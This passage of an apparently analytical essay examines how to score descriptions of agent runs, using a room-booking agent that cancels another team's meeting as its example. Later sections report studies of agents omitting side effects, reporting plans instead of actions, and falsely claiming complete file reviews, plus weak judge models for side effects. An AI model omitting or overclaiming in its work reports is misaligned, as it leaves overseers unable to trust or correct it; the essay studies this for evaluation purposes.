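| e5 becomes eight clicks, and "booked Room B" covers none of them | 13 | 1/13 | 0.14 |
| e5 becomes eight clicks, and "booked Room B" covers all of them | 13 | 9/13 | 0.82 |

The last two rows differ only in how the judge treats detail. "Booked Room B" doesn't strictly entail any particular click, but most people would find it silly to call the clicks omissions. Splitting e5 also reduces the cancellation from one event in six to one in thirteen, so leaving it out lowers coverage less.

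Splitting a description into more claims changes its support in the same way. D's support is 1/2 if we count its reason as one claim and 1/3 if we count it as two, and neither split is obviously wrong.

People agree less about smaller units, so using them doesn't solve the problem. On one of the two sets of videos in Liu and Wan's study, the students' agreement was 0.741 for paragraphs, 0.647 for sentences and 0.564 for words, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

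A scorer should keep the units fixed by drawing up one list of events for each trajectory before reading any descriptions, and by splitting all descriptions by the same rule. Differences between scores for the same trajectory then reflect differences in the descriptions. Comparing scores across trajectories remains risky because a run with many routine steps lowers the coverage of every normal description.

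### Turning the trajectory into text

Entailment normally relates two texts, so scoring first requires a written version of the trajectory. Anything that version omits affects both scores. If the log of the room booking left out the cancellation (e4), A's coverage would rise from 2/6 to 2/5. The only well-supported claim from D, the one teacher who reported the cancellation, would become undetermined, and D's F1 would drop to zero.

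The appendix to *ARGUS* contains evidence that this happens with videos. Twenty-six student volunteers watched the original clips, checked GPT-4o's verdicts line by line, and agreed with 91.26% of them. In about three quarters of the disagreements, GPT-4o had rejected a visual description that the students considered correct. The usual reason was probably that the reference omitted a detail, such as a flower in the background.

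About two thirds of the sentences that ARGUS counted as errors were undetermined, and only a third contradicted the reference. Both carry a penalty of 1, so a true detail missing from the reference is penalized as much as a false one. Better references would help, but most of those in ARGUS were drafted by GPT-4o and then corrected by people. If both missed a detail, leaving it out can't count as an omission, and a model that includes it may lose points.

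A judge that watches the video avoids this problem. For *VidOmni-Bench*, people watched videos of up to 90 minutes and labelled the sentences of model-written captions as correct or incorrect. Other models then had to find the incorrect ones. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with sound, found 39.9% of the incorrect sentences in an average caption, and 54.7% of the sentences it flagged were incorrect. Its F1 was 41.7%. These results show that direct checking would currently let many false claims through, but they don't show that judging from text is better, because the videos were much longer than those in ARGUS.

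(These are averages over captions, which can behave oddly. GPT-5 mini had an average F1 of 28.9%, lower than both its precision of 39.3% and its recall of 33.2%. A single caption can't produce this pattern, since a harmonic mean always lies between its two ingredients. A scorer that reports averages should therefore say whether it averaged F1 or calculated F1 from the averages.)

Software agents have an advantage here because much of what they do is already in text. But a log that contains every command can still leave out some of what the commands did. For example, it may record only that the agent deleted calendar entry 4831. To establish that the entry belonged to another team, the scorer has to check what the calendar contained before the deletion.

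### Entailment as a probability

So far, a claim has counted either in full or not at all. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, replace the verdict with a probability between 0 and 1. They asked crowd workers how likely one sentence was to be true given another.

One of the starting sentences is "A man is singing into a microphone." An older dataset labels five possible continuations neutral, which corresponds to undetermined, but the workers gave them very different probabilities. Their estimates included 95% for the man performing a song, 84% for him performing on stage, 14% for him performing in a bar and 0.6% for him singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium.

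Chen and colleagues collected ratings for 61,597 pairs of sentences from two or three workers per pair. In the training data, the average rating was 0.93 for pairs originally labelled *entailed*, 0.43 for neutral pairs and 0.02 for contradictions.

These probabilities measure something different from support. If a claim has a probability of 0.5, the evidence leaves it open. A description with a support of 0.5 might contain one claim that is certainly true and another that is certainly false. The link between them is an average. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of a description's n claims, then

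expected share of true claims = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

This holds even if the claims depend on one another. The probability that the whole description is true is a different number. If two independent claims each have a 0.5 probability of being true, the expected share of true claims is 0.5, but the probability that both are true is 0.25. If one claim is certainly true and the other certainly false, the expected share is still 0.5, but the probability that both are true is zero.

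Probabilities can also give credit for a plausible guess. The room-booking log contains no evidence about the agent's reasons, so the verdict on the reason D gives is undetermined and adds nothing to D's support. If a judge gives that reason a probability of 0.3 because such reasons are fairly common, D's expected share of true claims is 0.65. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) defines probability in a way that is better suited to checking descriptions. The probability is based only on the evidence presented, and a claim that is plausible in general but unsupported by that evidence should score low.

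It is unclear how much the ratings depend on evidence. Chen and colleagues trained a model on only the second sentence of each pair, which is like judging a description without the log. Its predictions still correlated with the human ratings at 0.41, compared with 0.63 for a model given both sentences.

*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) criticises the ratings because they fit poorly with the spread of labels people had chosen for the same pairs in the older dataset. The workers' scale ran from "impossible" at 0 to "very likely" at 1, with no separate mark for certainty, so a rating of 1 may mean something weaker than entailment.

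Without help, language models tend to give only a few common probabilities, such as 10% or 75% (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Always Tell Me The Odds*). Wang and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and train a model to assign a probability to each interval. The estimate is the average of the intervals' values, weighted by their probabilities, so it can fall between those values.

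*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* applies the same idea to video and sound, without turning them into text first. When the trained model judged claims about videos from the pictures alone, its mean squared error against human ratings was 0.078, a typical error of about 28 percentage points. The best untrained model, with roughly ten times as many parameters, was typically off by about 32 points. The test covered only ten topics and used four annotators. Errors of this size would make the probability of a single claim unreliable, although they might partly cancel out over a long description.

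Even perfect probabilities wouldn't fix the score for A. Suppose a reader of "booked Room B and invited five colleagues" assigns a probability of 0.95 to opening the calendar, 0.6 to a search, 0.05 to a search that found nothing and 0.02 to a cancelled booking. The other two events are certain. Averaging the six probabilities raises A's coverage from 0.33 to 0.60 and its F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. A now gets credit for routine steps that a reader can infer, but the missing cancellation, which a reader is least likely to guess, lowers its score no more than any other missing event.

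## Scoring with models that write or follow descriptions

Support and coverage both depend on how a scorer divides the texts. Two other scores avoid this problem because they don't require a list of claims or events. One comes from a *speaker model*, which writes descriptions of trajectories, and the other from a *listener model* (or follower), which acts on descriptions.

### Two probabilities

For a description d of a trajectory τ, the scores are

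speaker score = P_S(d | τ)

listener score = P_L(τ | d)

The speaker score is the probability that a good describer who saw τ would write d. The listener score is the probability that someone who follows d from the same starting point would reproduce τ. Exact repeats are rare, so scorers usually measure how closely the follower's run resembles the original.

When the office agent starts work, other teams have booked every room. Suppose it could still get Room B in four ways: by cancelling the other team's booking, by asking that team to give up the room, by moving their meeting to another day, or by going to the building manager. Suppose also that the four are equally likely in advance and that the runs are otherwise identical. Description A is true of all four, while a fuller description that mentions the cancellation is true of only one. If the speaker says A 40% of the time after each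 of the four runs, and the fuller description 5% of the time after a cancellation, the scores for the run with the cancellation are:

| Description | Speaker score | Listener score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "booked Room B and invited five colleagues" | 0.40 | 1/4 |
| "cancelled another team's booking of Room B, booked it and invited five colleagues" | 0.05 | 1 |

The listener scores follow from Bayes' rule if the listener knows how the speaker talks:

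P_L(τ | d) = P_S(d | τ) · P(τ) / Σ P_S(d | τ′) · P(τ′)

The sum is over all possible trajectories τ′. For A, this gives (0.40 × 1/4) / (4 × 0.40 × 1/4) = 1/4. If a description fits n equally likely runs equally well, its listener score is 1/n, however natural it sounds.

A more careful speaker might still say A 40% of the time after the other three runs, but only 1% of the time after a cancellation. A's listener score for the cancellation would then drop to 0.01/1.21, or about 0.8%. The listener could then treat silence about a cancellation as evidence that there wasn't one.

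Speaker scores also depend on wording. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.5, a seven-word description has a probability of 0.8% and a twenty-word description about 0.0001%. Averaging the log-probability over the words corrects for length but not for paraphrases. "Reserved Room B" and "booked Room B" are equally accurate, but each takes probability away from the other.

### The teacher's probability as a measure of success

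The hidden reward that Misra and colleagues use for their theory of hindsight instruction is a speaker score. The total shortfall after T rounds is

Σ [max over τ′ of P_T(x | τ′, s) − P_T(x | τ, s)]

where P_T is the teacher's distribution, and x, s and τ are the request, the situation and the agent's trajectory in each round. Comparing the agent with the best available trajectory removes part of the wording problem, since even a perfect run may get the exact words of the request only rarely.

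Misra and colleagues considered two alternatives, log-probabilities and the listener version, P(τ | x, s). Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so a single trajectory that the teacher would never describe as x would make the shortfall infinite. The listener version would require them to assume a prior probability for each trajectory, P(τ) in Bayes' rule.

Their algorithm estimates from past rounds how the teacher talks. It then adds a bonus to trajectories unlike those it has tried and picks the one with the highest total. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, its shortfall is at most of order

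B·√(T r log(1 + TB)) + √(T r log(T|F|/δ) · log(1 + TB))

The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, regardless of how many trajectories are possible. This guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The teacher's probability is a product of two lists of r numbers, f(x) · g(τ, s), one for the request and one for the trajectory in its situation.
- The agent knows g in advance.
- The true f belongs to a known set F, and every member of F yields valid probabilities.
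- Neither list is longer than B, when treated as a vector.

In a synthetic task that met the assumptions, the algorithm's total shortfall was 12.3% lower than that of the next best method. In a second task, the agent chose an image to match an instruction built from a template. The first assumption didn't hold in that task, and the advantage was 4.8%. Neither experiment involved human teachers or multi-step runs.

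Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only differences between runs that affect how likely the teacher is to give a particular description. Suppose the request is to book Room B and invite five colleagues, and the teacher is equally likely to describe any of the four runs in the words of that request. Then all four have the same hidden reward. If no other run does better, an agent that cancels the booking every time has a shortfall of zero.

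### Following descriptions to test them

The simulated teachers in the original experiments on learning from descriptions rely on the listener score. In principle, Nguyen and colleagues want a teacher who chooses descriptions in proportion to it:

P(d | τ) ∝ P_L(τ | d)

Turning this into probabilities would require a sum over every possible description, so they approximate it:

1. If the agent's run is close enough to a correct run for the original request, the teacher returns a request that a person wrote for that correct run.
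2. Otherwise, a speaker model writes a few candidate descriptions, five for navigation and ten for word editing.
3. A follower, trained on the same human data as the speaker, carries out each candidate from the agent's starting point.
4. The teacher keeps the candidates whose runs are similar enough to the agent's.
5. The teacher picks at random from the survivors and an empty description, all with equal probability.

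If only one candidate survives, the agent gets an empty description half the time. If none survive, it always does.

In navigation, a candidate is "similar enough" if it scores at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher is no more likely to choose a candidate that scores 1, by leading the follower along exactly the same path, than one that scores 0.51. It treats a candidate that scores 0.49 the same as one that leads to the wrong end of the house. The threshold turns the graded similarity into another match-or-mismatch check, so the agent never learns how well a description fitted.

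One run may not be enough for the test, as word editing shows. The teacher sees only the words before and after the edit. If the agent turns "embolden" into "emboldec", the teacher could write "replace all n with c" or "replace the last letter with c", and a follower would get the same result from either. A second pair, in which "now" becomes "cow", rules out the last-letter version. The teacher therefore looks at five pairs, and a candidate description is kept only if the follower gets all five right.

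### How close two paths are

The navigation score comes from Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*. Dynamic time warping matches the points of a reference path R with those of another path Q. The matching has to start with both first points, end with both last points and never go backwards, but a point can have several partners. DTW(R, Q) is the smallest total distance between partners that any such matching achieves. The normalised version is

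nDTW(R, Q) = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · D))

where |R| is the number of points in the reference path and D is the distance from the goal that still counts as success, 3 metres in the simulated houses. A second version, SDTW, equals nDTW if Q ends within D of the goal and zero otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues use SDTW. With D at 3 metres, their cutoff of 0.5 allows a total deviation of about 2.1 metres for each point of the agent's path, as long as the follower ends up in the right place.

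A description can therefore omit part of the path and still score well. Suppose the agent's path has ten points, one of them in a side room 3 metres off the direct route, and the description leaves out the side room. A follower who takes the direct route has a DTW of 3, so the score is exp(−3/30), or 0.90.

Ilharco and colleagues say that their measure suits any sequence of actions for which a distance between single elements exists. For the room booking, we could set the distance between two events to 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, and set D to 1. A follower of A who asks the other team instead of cancelling their booking then differs from the agent in one event out of six and scores exp(−1/6), or 0.85. A's similarity score, averaged over the four equally likely runs, is 0.88, although a follower repeats the agent's actual run only a quarter of the time. Users of the measure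 have to choose the distance between asking and cancelling, and a distance of 1 lowers the score only slightly.

The evidence for nDTW concerns paths. Nine people ranked computer-generated paths by which one they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to follow a given route. Excluding ties, nDTW matched their rankings better than its closest competitor in 162 of 208 cases. Ilharco and colleagues also used gains in nDTW as a reward during training. On a set of winding routes, the average nDTW was 30.4% with this reward and 26.9% with a reward for approaching the goal. The success rates were nearly the same, at 28.5% and 28.7% respectively. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still includes both nDTW and SDTW among the standard measures.

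### Weak followers

A low listener score can come from a bad description or a bad follower. On the navigation task of Nguyen and colleagues, even an agent trained by imitation learning reached the goal only 32% to 36% of the time. If the teacher's follower were about that good, the filter would reject roughly two thirds of good descriptions. If there were five good candidates and the follower failed on each independently, at least one would still pass 88% of the time. But a follower that gets lost on a staircase will probably get lost with all five, so the filter would systematically remove descriptions of difficult runs.

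People aren't perfect followers either. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, had 37 people follow written directions through simulated houses in nearly 12,000 attempts. On one set of 340 routes, they compared directions that people had written with damaged versions and with machine-written ones:

| Directions | Average words | Reached the goal | SDTW |
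|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 54.1 | 75.1% | 63.1 |
| With a part removed or repeated, or the sentences reordered | 52.0 | 62.6% | 49.9 |
| With direction words swapped | 54.8 | 58.9% | 45.9 |
| With objects or places swapped | 55.1 | 51.3% | 40.6 |
| Best speaker model | 22.3 | 47.7% | 36.9 |
| Templates | 71.2 | 43.6% | 33.3 |

People often reached the goal despite missing or jumbled steps, so reaching it is an insensitive test of completeness. But the table groups removed parts with repeated and reordered ones, and removal alone may have done more harm. False landmarks did more harm than this group of changes, as one would expect if followers can fill a gap more easily than they can recover from a wrong turn.

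Zhao and colleagues also tested which automatic scores predict how well people follow directions. Four popular scores that compare a text's wording with reference texts (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr) were ineffective. A fifth, SPICE, was useful for comparing whole systems across many sets of directions. For one set of directions, the best predictor was a model that encodes the text and the path separately and measures how similar the encodings are. It did better than scores based on navigation agents, which are a kind of listener score.

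That model was trained on human directions paired with their paths, along with mismatched and deliberately damaged pairs. It still detected changes to the steps less reliably than other damage. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 82.2 at distinguishing intact directions from ones with missing, repeated or reordered parts, and 93.3 at detecting reversed paths. A model not trained to spot such damage would probably miss more omissions.

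### Followers with habits

A strong follower can give an incomplete description too high a score. Suppose the follower, like the office agent, almost always cancels someone's booking when no room is free. Given A, it has a 97% chance of cancelling and a 1% chance of doing each of the other three things. A's listener score for the run with the cancellation is then 0.97, up from 0.25, though A still doesn't mention the cancellation.

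Dividing the listener score by the probability of the run without any description doesn't correct for this, because the divisor is the same for every description of that run and so can't change their order. The scorer needs a follower that understands the teacher's language without sharing the agent's habits. A follower that cancels only 1% of the time would give A a score of 0.01.

The agent is therefore a bad choice of follower for its own descriptions. In training, it maximises the logarithm of the listener score, apart from the contribution of chance events in the environment. Once it has trained on A together with the cancellation, it will tend to give that pair a high score.

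Two systems for software agents nevertheless use the same agent, or the same underlying model, to check new instructions. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) starts with an agent's random exploration of websites and other tools. A language model writes an instruction for the run, an agent follows that instruction, and the model writes a new instruction for the new run. This continues until the same model, given a different prompt, judges that the run and instruction match, or until five rounds have passed. The accepted pairs then serve as worked examples for the agent. On ten web tasks, the average score was 46.8% without examples, 53.0% with examples from a single round of labelling, and 61.0% with examples from repeated rounds.

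The round trips change the run to fit the instruction. If the model labels the cancelled booking as "book Room B and invite five colleagues" and the agent then asks the other team for the room, the new pair is a good example, but it doesn't describe the original run. After several rounds, the remaining pairs cover only what the model describes easily and the agent tends to do. When Murty and colleagues applied the method to flight bookings, every example was for a flight in December. Misunderstandings shared by the model and the agent can also survive. Removing the wrong pairs by hand raised the average score on the web tasks by a further 7 percentage points.

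Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, make one round trip. A language model writes a new task that a failed run would have solved, the agent attempts this task from scratch, and a grader marks the attempt. About half of the failures became passes. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this involved only about ten failed runs. (They also report that the mix of passes and failures went from 50/50 to roughly 66/33. Turning half of the failures into passes would give 75/25, while adding the new runs to the old ones would leave the mix at 50/50.)

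The grader checks whether the agent completed the new task, and the agent doesn't have to repeat what it did before. Kirtania and colleagues consider this an advantage because they use the runs to write advice for the agent, and different runs provide more material. On OSWorld, adding the relabelled runs raised the success rate from 56.8% to 61.7%. But a pass is weak evidence that the new task described the old run. An agent given A as a task would pass whether it cancelled the other booking or asked first.

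Running the agent again is also slow. Relabelling and re-running those ten runs took about half an hour, longer than AgentHER needed to process 3,000 runs without repeating any. Re-running also requires restoring the environment to its earlier state, which is easy in a benchmark but difficult in an office where the other team has already received the cancellation notice.

### Long lists of steps

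A perfectly literal follower considers every run that fits the description. Adding a true claim can only rule out other runs, so it never lowers the listener score, and the safest description is a list of every click. Longer descriptions may not help human followers in the same way. The templates used by Zhao and colleagues produced the longest directions, but people reached the goal less often with them than with the best speaker model's directions, which were less than a third as long. This is only weak evidence about length, because the templates also differed in style and choice of landmarks.

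The speaker score counteracts long lists, because hardly anyone would describe a run click by click. The simulated teacher of Nguyen and colleagues benefits from this by taking its candidates from a speaker model before testing them with a follower. A scorer could also multiply the two scores and give the listener a weight w:

combined score = P_S(d | τ) × P_L(τ | d)^w

With the numbers from the first table and w = 1, A scores 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, while the description that mentions the cancellation scores 0.05. The fuller description scores higher only if w is greater than 1.5. With the follower that cancels 97% of the time, w would have to be greater than 68. If that follower also misread the fuller description 4% of the time, A would have the higher listener score as well, and no positive w would rank the fuller description first.

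## Omitted side effects

Plain coverage gives the same credit for mentioning that the agent opened a calendar as for mentioning that it cancelled someone's meeting. Two more descriptions of the room booking show what goes wrong:

- (P) "opened the calendar, searched for rooms, booked Room B and invited five colleagues"
- (Q) "cancelled another team's booking of Room B, booked it and invited five colleagues"

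Every claim in both descriptions is true, so both have a support of 1. P covers four of the six events and Q covers three, so P's coverage is higher (0.67 versus 0.50). But P omits the one event that somebody is likely to complain about.

### Weighted coverage

The obvious remedy is to give each event i a weight wᵢ. If cᵢ is 1 when the description entails event i and 0 when it doesn't, then

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

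With equal weights, this is plain coverage. Suppose instead that the cancellation (e4) has a weight of 5, the booking (e5) a weight of 3, the invitations (e6) a weight of 1, and everything else a weight of 0:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | e1, e2, e5, e6 | e4, e5, e6 |
| Plain coverage | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Weighted coverage | 4/9 = 0.44 | 9/9 = 1.00 |

The ranking of P and Q hardly depends on the exact weights. Both descriptions cover e5 and e6, so Q scores higher whenever e4 weighs more than e1 and e2 together. People who disagree about whether a cancelled booking should have a weight of 5 or 50 would still rank the two descriptions the same way.

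The exact numbers do matter if descriptions have to reach a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, P fails only if e4 weighs more than e5 and e6 combined. A fixed weight also affects the score less when the run is longer. If an agent takes 58 ordinary steps with a weight of 1 each and cancels a booking with a weight of 5, a description that omits only the cancellation scores 58/63, or 0.92.

A scorer can avoid this by reserving a fixed share s of the total for side effects:

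weighted coverage = (1 − s) × coverage of the other events + s × coverage of the side effects

With s = 0.6, a description that leaves out every side effect can't score above 0.4, however long the run was. If there were no side effects, the scorer uses the first coverage alone. Side effects still need different weights, or mentioning two trivial ones would largely make up for leaving out a serious one.

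Heavier weights also make a scorer more lenient toward made-up claims. Description D includes the cancellation but gives a made-up reason for it, while A omits the cancellation and contains nothing made up. With the weights in the table, A has an F1 of 0.62 and D has 0.53, counting D's reason as one claim. D scores higher than A once the weight of e4 exceeds about 6.5. The other team would probably prefer D because it tells them what happened to their room, but an agent trained on D would also learn the made-up reason.

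Q's perfect score is also a little too high. Q leaves out e3, the failed search, so a reader might think the agent cancelled a meeting while other rooms were free. Giving e3 a small weight would be fairer.

### Where the weights come from

One way to set the weights is by how far the change each event made is from what the user requested. If a user asks for a room and another team loses theirs as a result, that loss gets a high weight because the request didn't call for it. Opening the calendar wasn't requested either, but it gets no weight because it changes nothing. Distance alone would also give the booking itself a weight of zero, but it needs some weight because readers want to know whether the agent did what they asked.

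Reversibility is easier to check automatically, at least for software. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) searched 355,942 actions by coding agents for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder with everything in it or overwriting a project's shared history. They found 1,148, or 0.3%. Reporting all of these commands rather than none would raise plain coverage, the share of actions mentioned, by only 0.3 percentage points across the whole collection.

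However, a search for known commands would match the deletion of a worthless temporary folder and miss the cancelled booking. Someone could restore that booking with a few clicks, but the other team may already have made different plans.

A third consideration is whether the side effect affects other people. The cancellation affects a team that had no say in it, whereas deleting the agent's own draft would affect nobody else. The invitations also affect people, but the recipients can decline them. Judging this may require information that isn't in the log, such as who owned the calendar entry.

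The scorer could also use how much each event would surprise a reader. If a reader gives an event probability p, the surprise on learning that it happened is −log₂ p bits. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the reader of A would get 0.1 bits from the calendar being opened, 0.7 from the search, 4.3 from the lack of free rooms and 5.6 from the cancellation. The last two events account for over 90% of the surprise, so A no longer gets much credit for steps that are easy to guess.

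However, these weights depend on the description. Someone who reads that no room was free and that the agent booked Room B will already suspect a side effect. To compare descriptions of the same run, the scorer should calculate the surprise once, for a reader who knows only the request. Surprise also doesn't measure harm. If the agent had switched the calendar to Danish and back, that would be very surprising but harmless.

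A more direct approach is to ask what the reader would do differently knowing the omitted facts. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares instructions based on a coding agent's report alone with those based on the report plus the missing facts. It also describes an earlier method, MED-OMIT, that links facts missing from medical summaries to simulated later decisions.

In the booking example, someone who reads P would probably do nothing, while someone who reads Q might write to the other team and apologise. Learning that the agent opened the calendar wouldn't change what either reader does. The cancellation therefore gets a high weight and opening the calendar gets none, without anyone having to quantify the harm. The drawback is that the scorer has to simulate a decision for every event, and the answer depends on the reader it simulates. A security auditor would react to different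 events than a colleague who only needs the room.

### Why silence misleads

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims. His maxim of quantity asks speakers to be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more informative than that. Readers rely on it to draw conclusions from what a description leaves out. Suppose a manager asks a colleague who watched the office agent what it did, and the colleague answers with P. The manager might reason like this:

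1. The colleague saw the whole run and is trying to be helpful.
2. I would obviously want to know if the agent had cancelled someone's meeting.
3. The colleague didn't mention anything like that.
4. So it presumably didn't happen.

The conclusion is false even though every claim in P is true. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "misleading without lying" among its uses. P doesn't rule out a cancellation, so the colleague could add "it also cancelled another team's booking" without retracting anything.

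Extra detail can make this worse. If the colleague mentions the opening of the calendar, the manager will assume that the colleague would have mentioned a cancellation too. A is less detailed and leaves more room for doubt. P is probably more misleading than A, but plain coverage scores it well above A (0.67 to 0.33), and weighted coverage gives both 0.44.

A side effect's absence from a report is good evidence that it didn't happen only if the agent usually reports such effects. If an agent mentions only 9% of its important deletions, a report that mentions none lowers the chance that one occurred from 10% to just 9.2%. A reader who doesn't know how rarely the agent mentions these deletions will be far too confident that none occurred.

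One solution is to ask every teacher to end by stating whether the agent changed anything the request didn't call for. P would then need a false claim to hide the cancellation, which an ordinary support check could catch.

Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, ran a similar test on agents. Alongside its answer, the agent fills in a record that must either list open items or explicitly state that there are none. In the test scenario, a search never returned its results, and a misleading answer would use the results of an older, narrower search instead. The main finding was that the record mirrored the prose, which suggests that requiring a record won't necessarily get a writer to disclose more, although a false statement in the record is still easier to check than an omission. The record comes from a tool that Rocchia wrote, which the paper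 declares as a conflict of interest.

An instruction to be honest may help more. Rocchia cites an earlier study by Huang and colleagues in which the sentence "Be honest in your response" substantially increased disclosure in most of the eight scenarios.

### How much do reports leave out?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure omissions in practice. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. Each session has a log of the agent's actions, and they treated the agent's last message as its report. A language model split the reports into claims. If a claim named a file or a command, they matched it to the first action that involved it, and a language model judged the claims that such rules couldn't place. Their score is

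omission = 1 − (actions that some claim matches) / (all actions)

The omission rate is one minus plain coverage. Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable log and report, its mean was 0.906 and its median 0.949, so reports referred to about one action in eleven on average.

Much of this figure follows from the method. The median session had 59 actions, the median report contained four claims, and each claim could match only one action. A report with four claims about such a session can't have an omission score below 0.93, however well the agent chose what to mention. The claim "Edited the config file" matches one action even if the agent edited the file ten times. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report is bound to be shorter than the log. They consider their figure conservative because the model was lenient in accepting claims, but the limit of one action per claim raises it.

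They also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A language model read only the report and listed the kinds of action the report implied, choosing from six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared the number of actions of each type with the log and found a mean F1 of 0.202 and a median of 0.143 over 5,289 sessions.

Length again explains most of this. A reader who lists four actions, all of the right type, for a 59-action session gets an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. The model also had instructions not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, whereas a human reader would add them without thinking. The score only compares types, so it can't distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one. Deleting a folder and running a test are both commands, so a reader who mistakes one for the other gets the same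 score.

Neither result therefore reveals how often agents hide something important. For that, we would need the omission rate for the 1,148 hard-to-undo commands on their own. The study does contain a hint that the overall rate isn't a good substitute. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher. (The abstract says there was no such relationship, but the regression found a small, statistically significant one.)

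Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared 2,327 reports with both the agent's stated plan and its log, measuring resemblance as the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the other text. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. This result seems to bear more directly on side effects, since they are often departures from what the agent set out to do.

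Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. A report can match the plan better than it matches the log only if the agent departed from the plan, because when the agent carries out the whole plan in order, the log contains every step of it. Agents may well sometimes report the plan instead of what they did, but this correlation is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

Their attempt to measure support failed, as they acknowledge. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim that the rules couldn't place, and a person checked 99 of its verdicts. The model accepted 67% of these claims, while the person accepted only 36%. They agreed on 56% of the claims, not much better than chance (κ = 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Scoring teachers' descriptions with an unchecked judge model could easily overestimate their support by a similar amount.

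### Leaving out what wasn't done

An agent can also leave out of its report something it failed to do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as checking mathematical proofs or looking for security problems in a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to read them all. The agents had to report how they scoped their review, so this information was clearly required in Grice's sense.

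Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent's tools had returned a single line that appears in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A judge model then read the agent's report together with a list of the unread files, and sorted the 774 runs as follows:

| What the report did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |
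| Left the gap out | 213 | 27.5% |
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, and their share ranges from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

False claims and omissions need different checks. Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 runs and never simply omitted the gap. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in 8 runs and omitted the gap in 54. A check for false claims would catch all of Opus 5's misleading reports but only 13% of Grok-4.6's. Grok-4.6 would look far more honest, although 76% of its incomplete runs were misleading, compared with 59% for Opus 5.

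Weighted coverage wouldn't help with the silent cases, because an unread file leaves no trace in the log. The scorer would have to list everything the request called for and add each missing step as its own event, such as "did not open file 12". That is simple for a file review, where the task defines the files. It is much harder for the room booking, because the request didn't mention asking the other team first, though most people would say the agent should have.

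Each task also contained one or more planted defects. Agents missed 32.4% of them in runs that touched every file, 42.0% in runs that did not mention the gap, 58.2% in runs that falsely claimed a complete review and 76.8% in runs that admitted the gap. Runs that admitted the gap were the worst at finding defects, but their readers at least knew that the files needed another look. A score for description quality should give these reports full credit for the admission, even though the work was poor.

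In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate part of the review to other agents. More runs then covered every file. But when a run still left something unread, the report omitted this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand a thorough review, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The agents were also reporting on themselves, while a teacher has no work of their own to make look better. A teacher who skims a long recording could still leave out the same gaps simply because they didn't notice them. (Coding agents also overstate what a real action achieved, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found, but that is an error of scope.)

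### Finding the side effects

A scorer can only penalise an omitted side effect that has been identified. The unread files were easy to list with a program. In most other settings, a person or a judge model has to find the side effects in the log, and judge models are not good at this.

The main test is *AgentRewardBench*, for which Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four web agents on 351 tasks. Experts labelled whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects, and whether it repeated a series of actions without getting closer to the goal. An agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user wanted only one gets a side-effect label, whether or not it achieved the goal.

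The judge models answered the same questions. The best F1 was 75.9% for success and 88.4% for repetition, but only 21.4% for side effects, where the lowest score was 11.0%. Because so few runs had a side effect, a judge that flagged every run would have scored 12.2%, and several of the judges did barely better than that.

More evidence didn't necessarily help. GPT-4o mini had a side-effect F1 of 10.8% when given both a screenshot and a text version of the final page, and 13.2% when given neither.

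Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer models on 292 of the runs:

| Judge | Side effects, F1 | Repetition, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 30.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 29.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 26.7% | 88.6% |

Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for set questions without writing text. Among the models that received a side-effect score, scores ranged from 6.5% to 35.3%. One model without a score never gave a side effect a probability above 0.425, so it flagged nothing.

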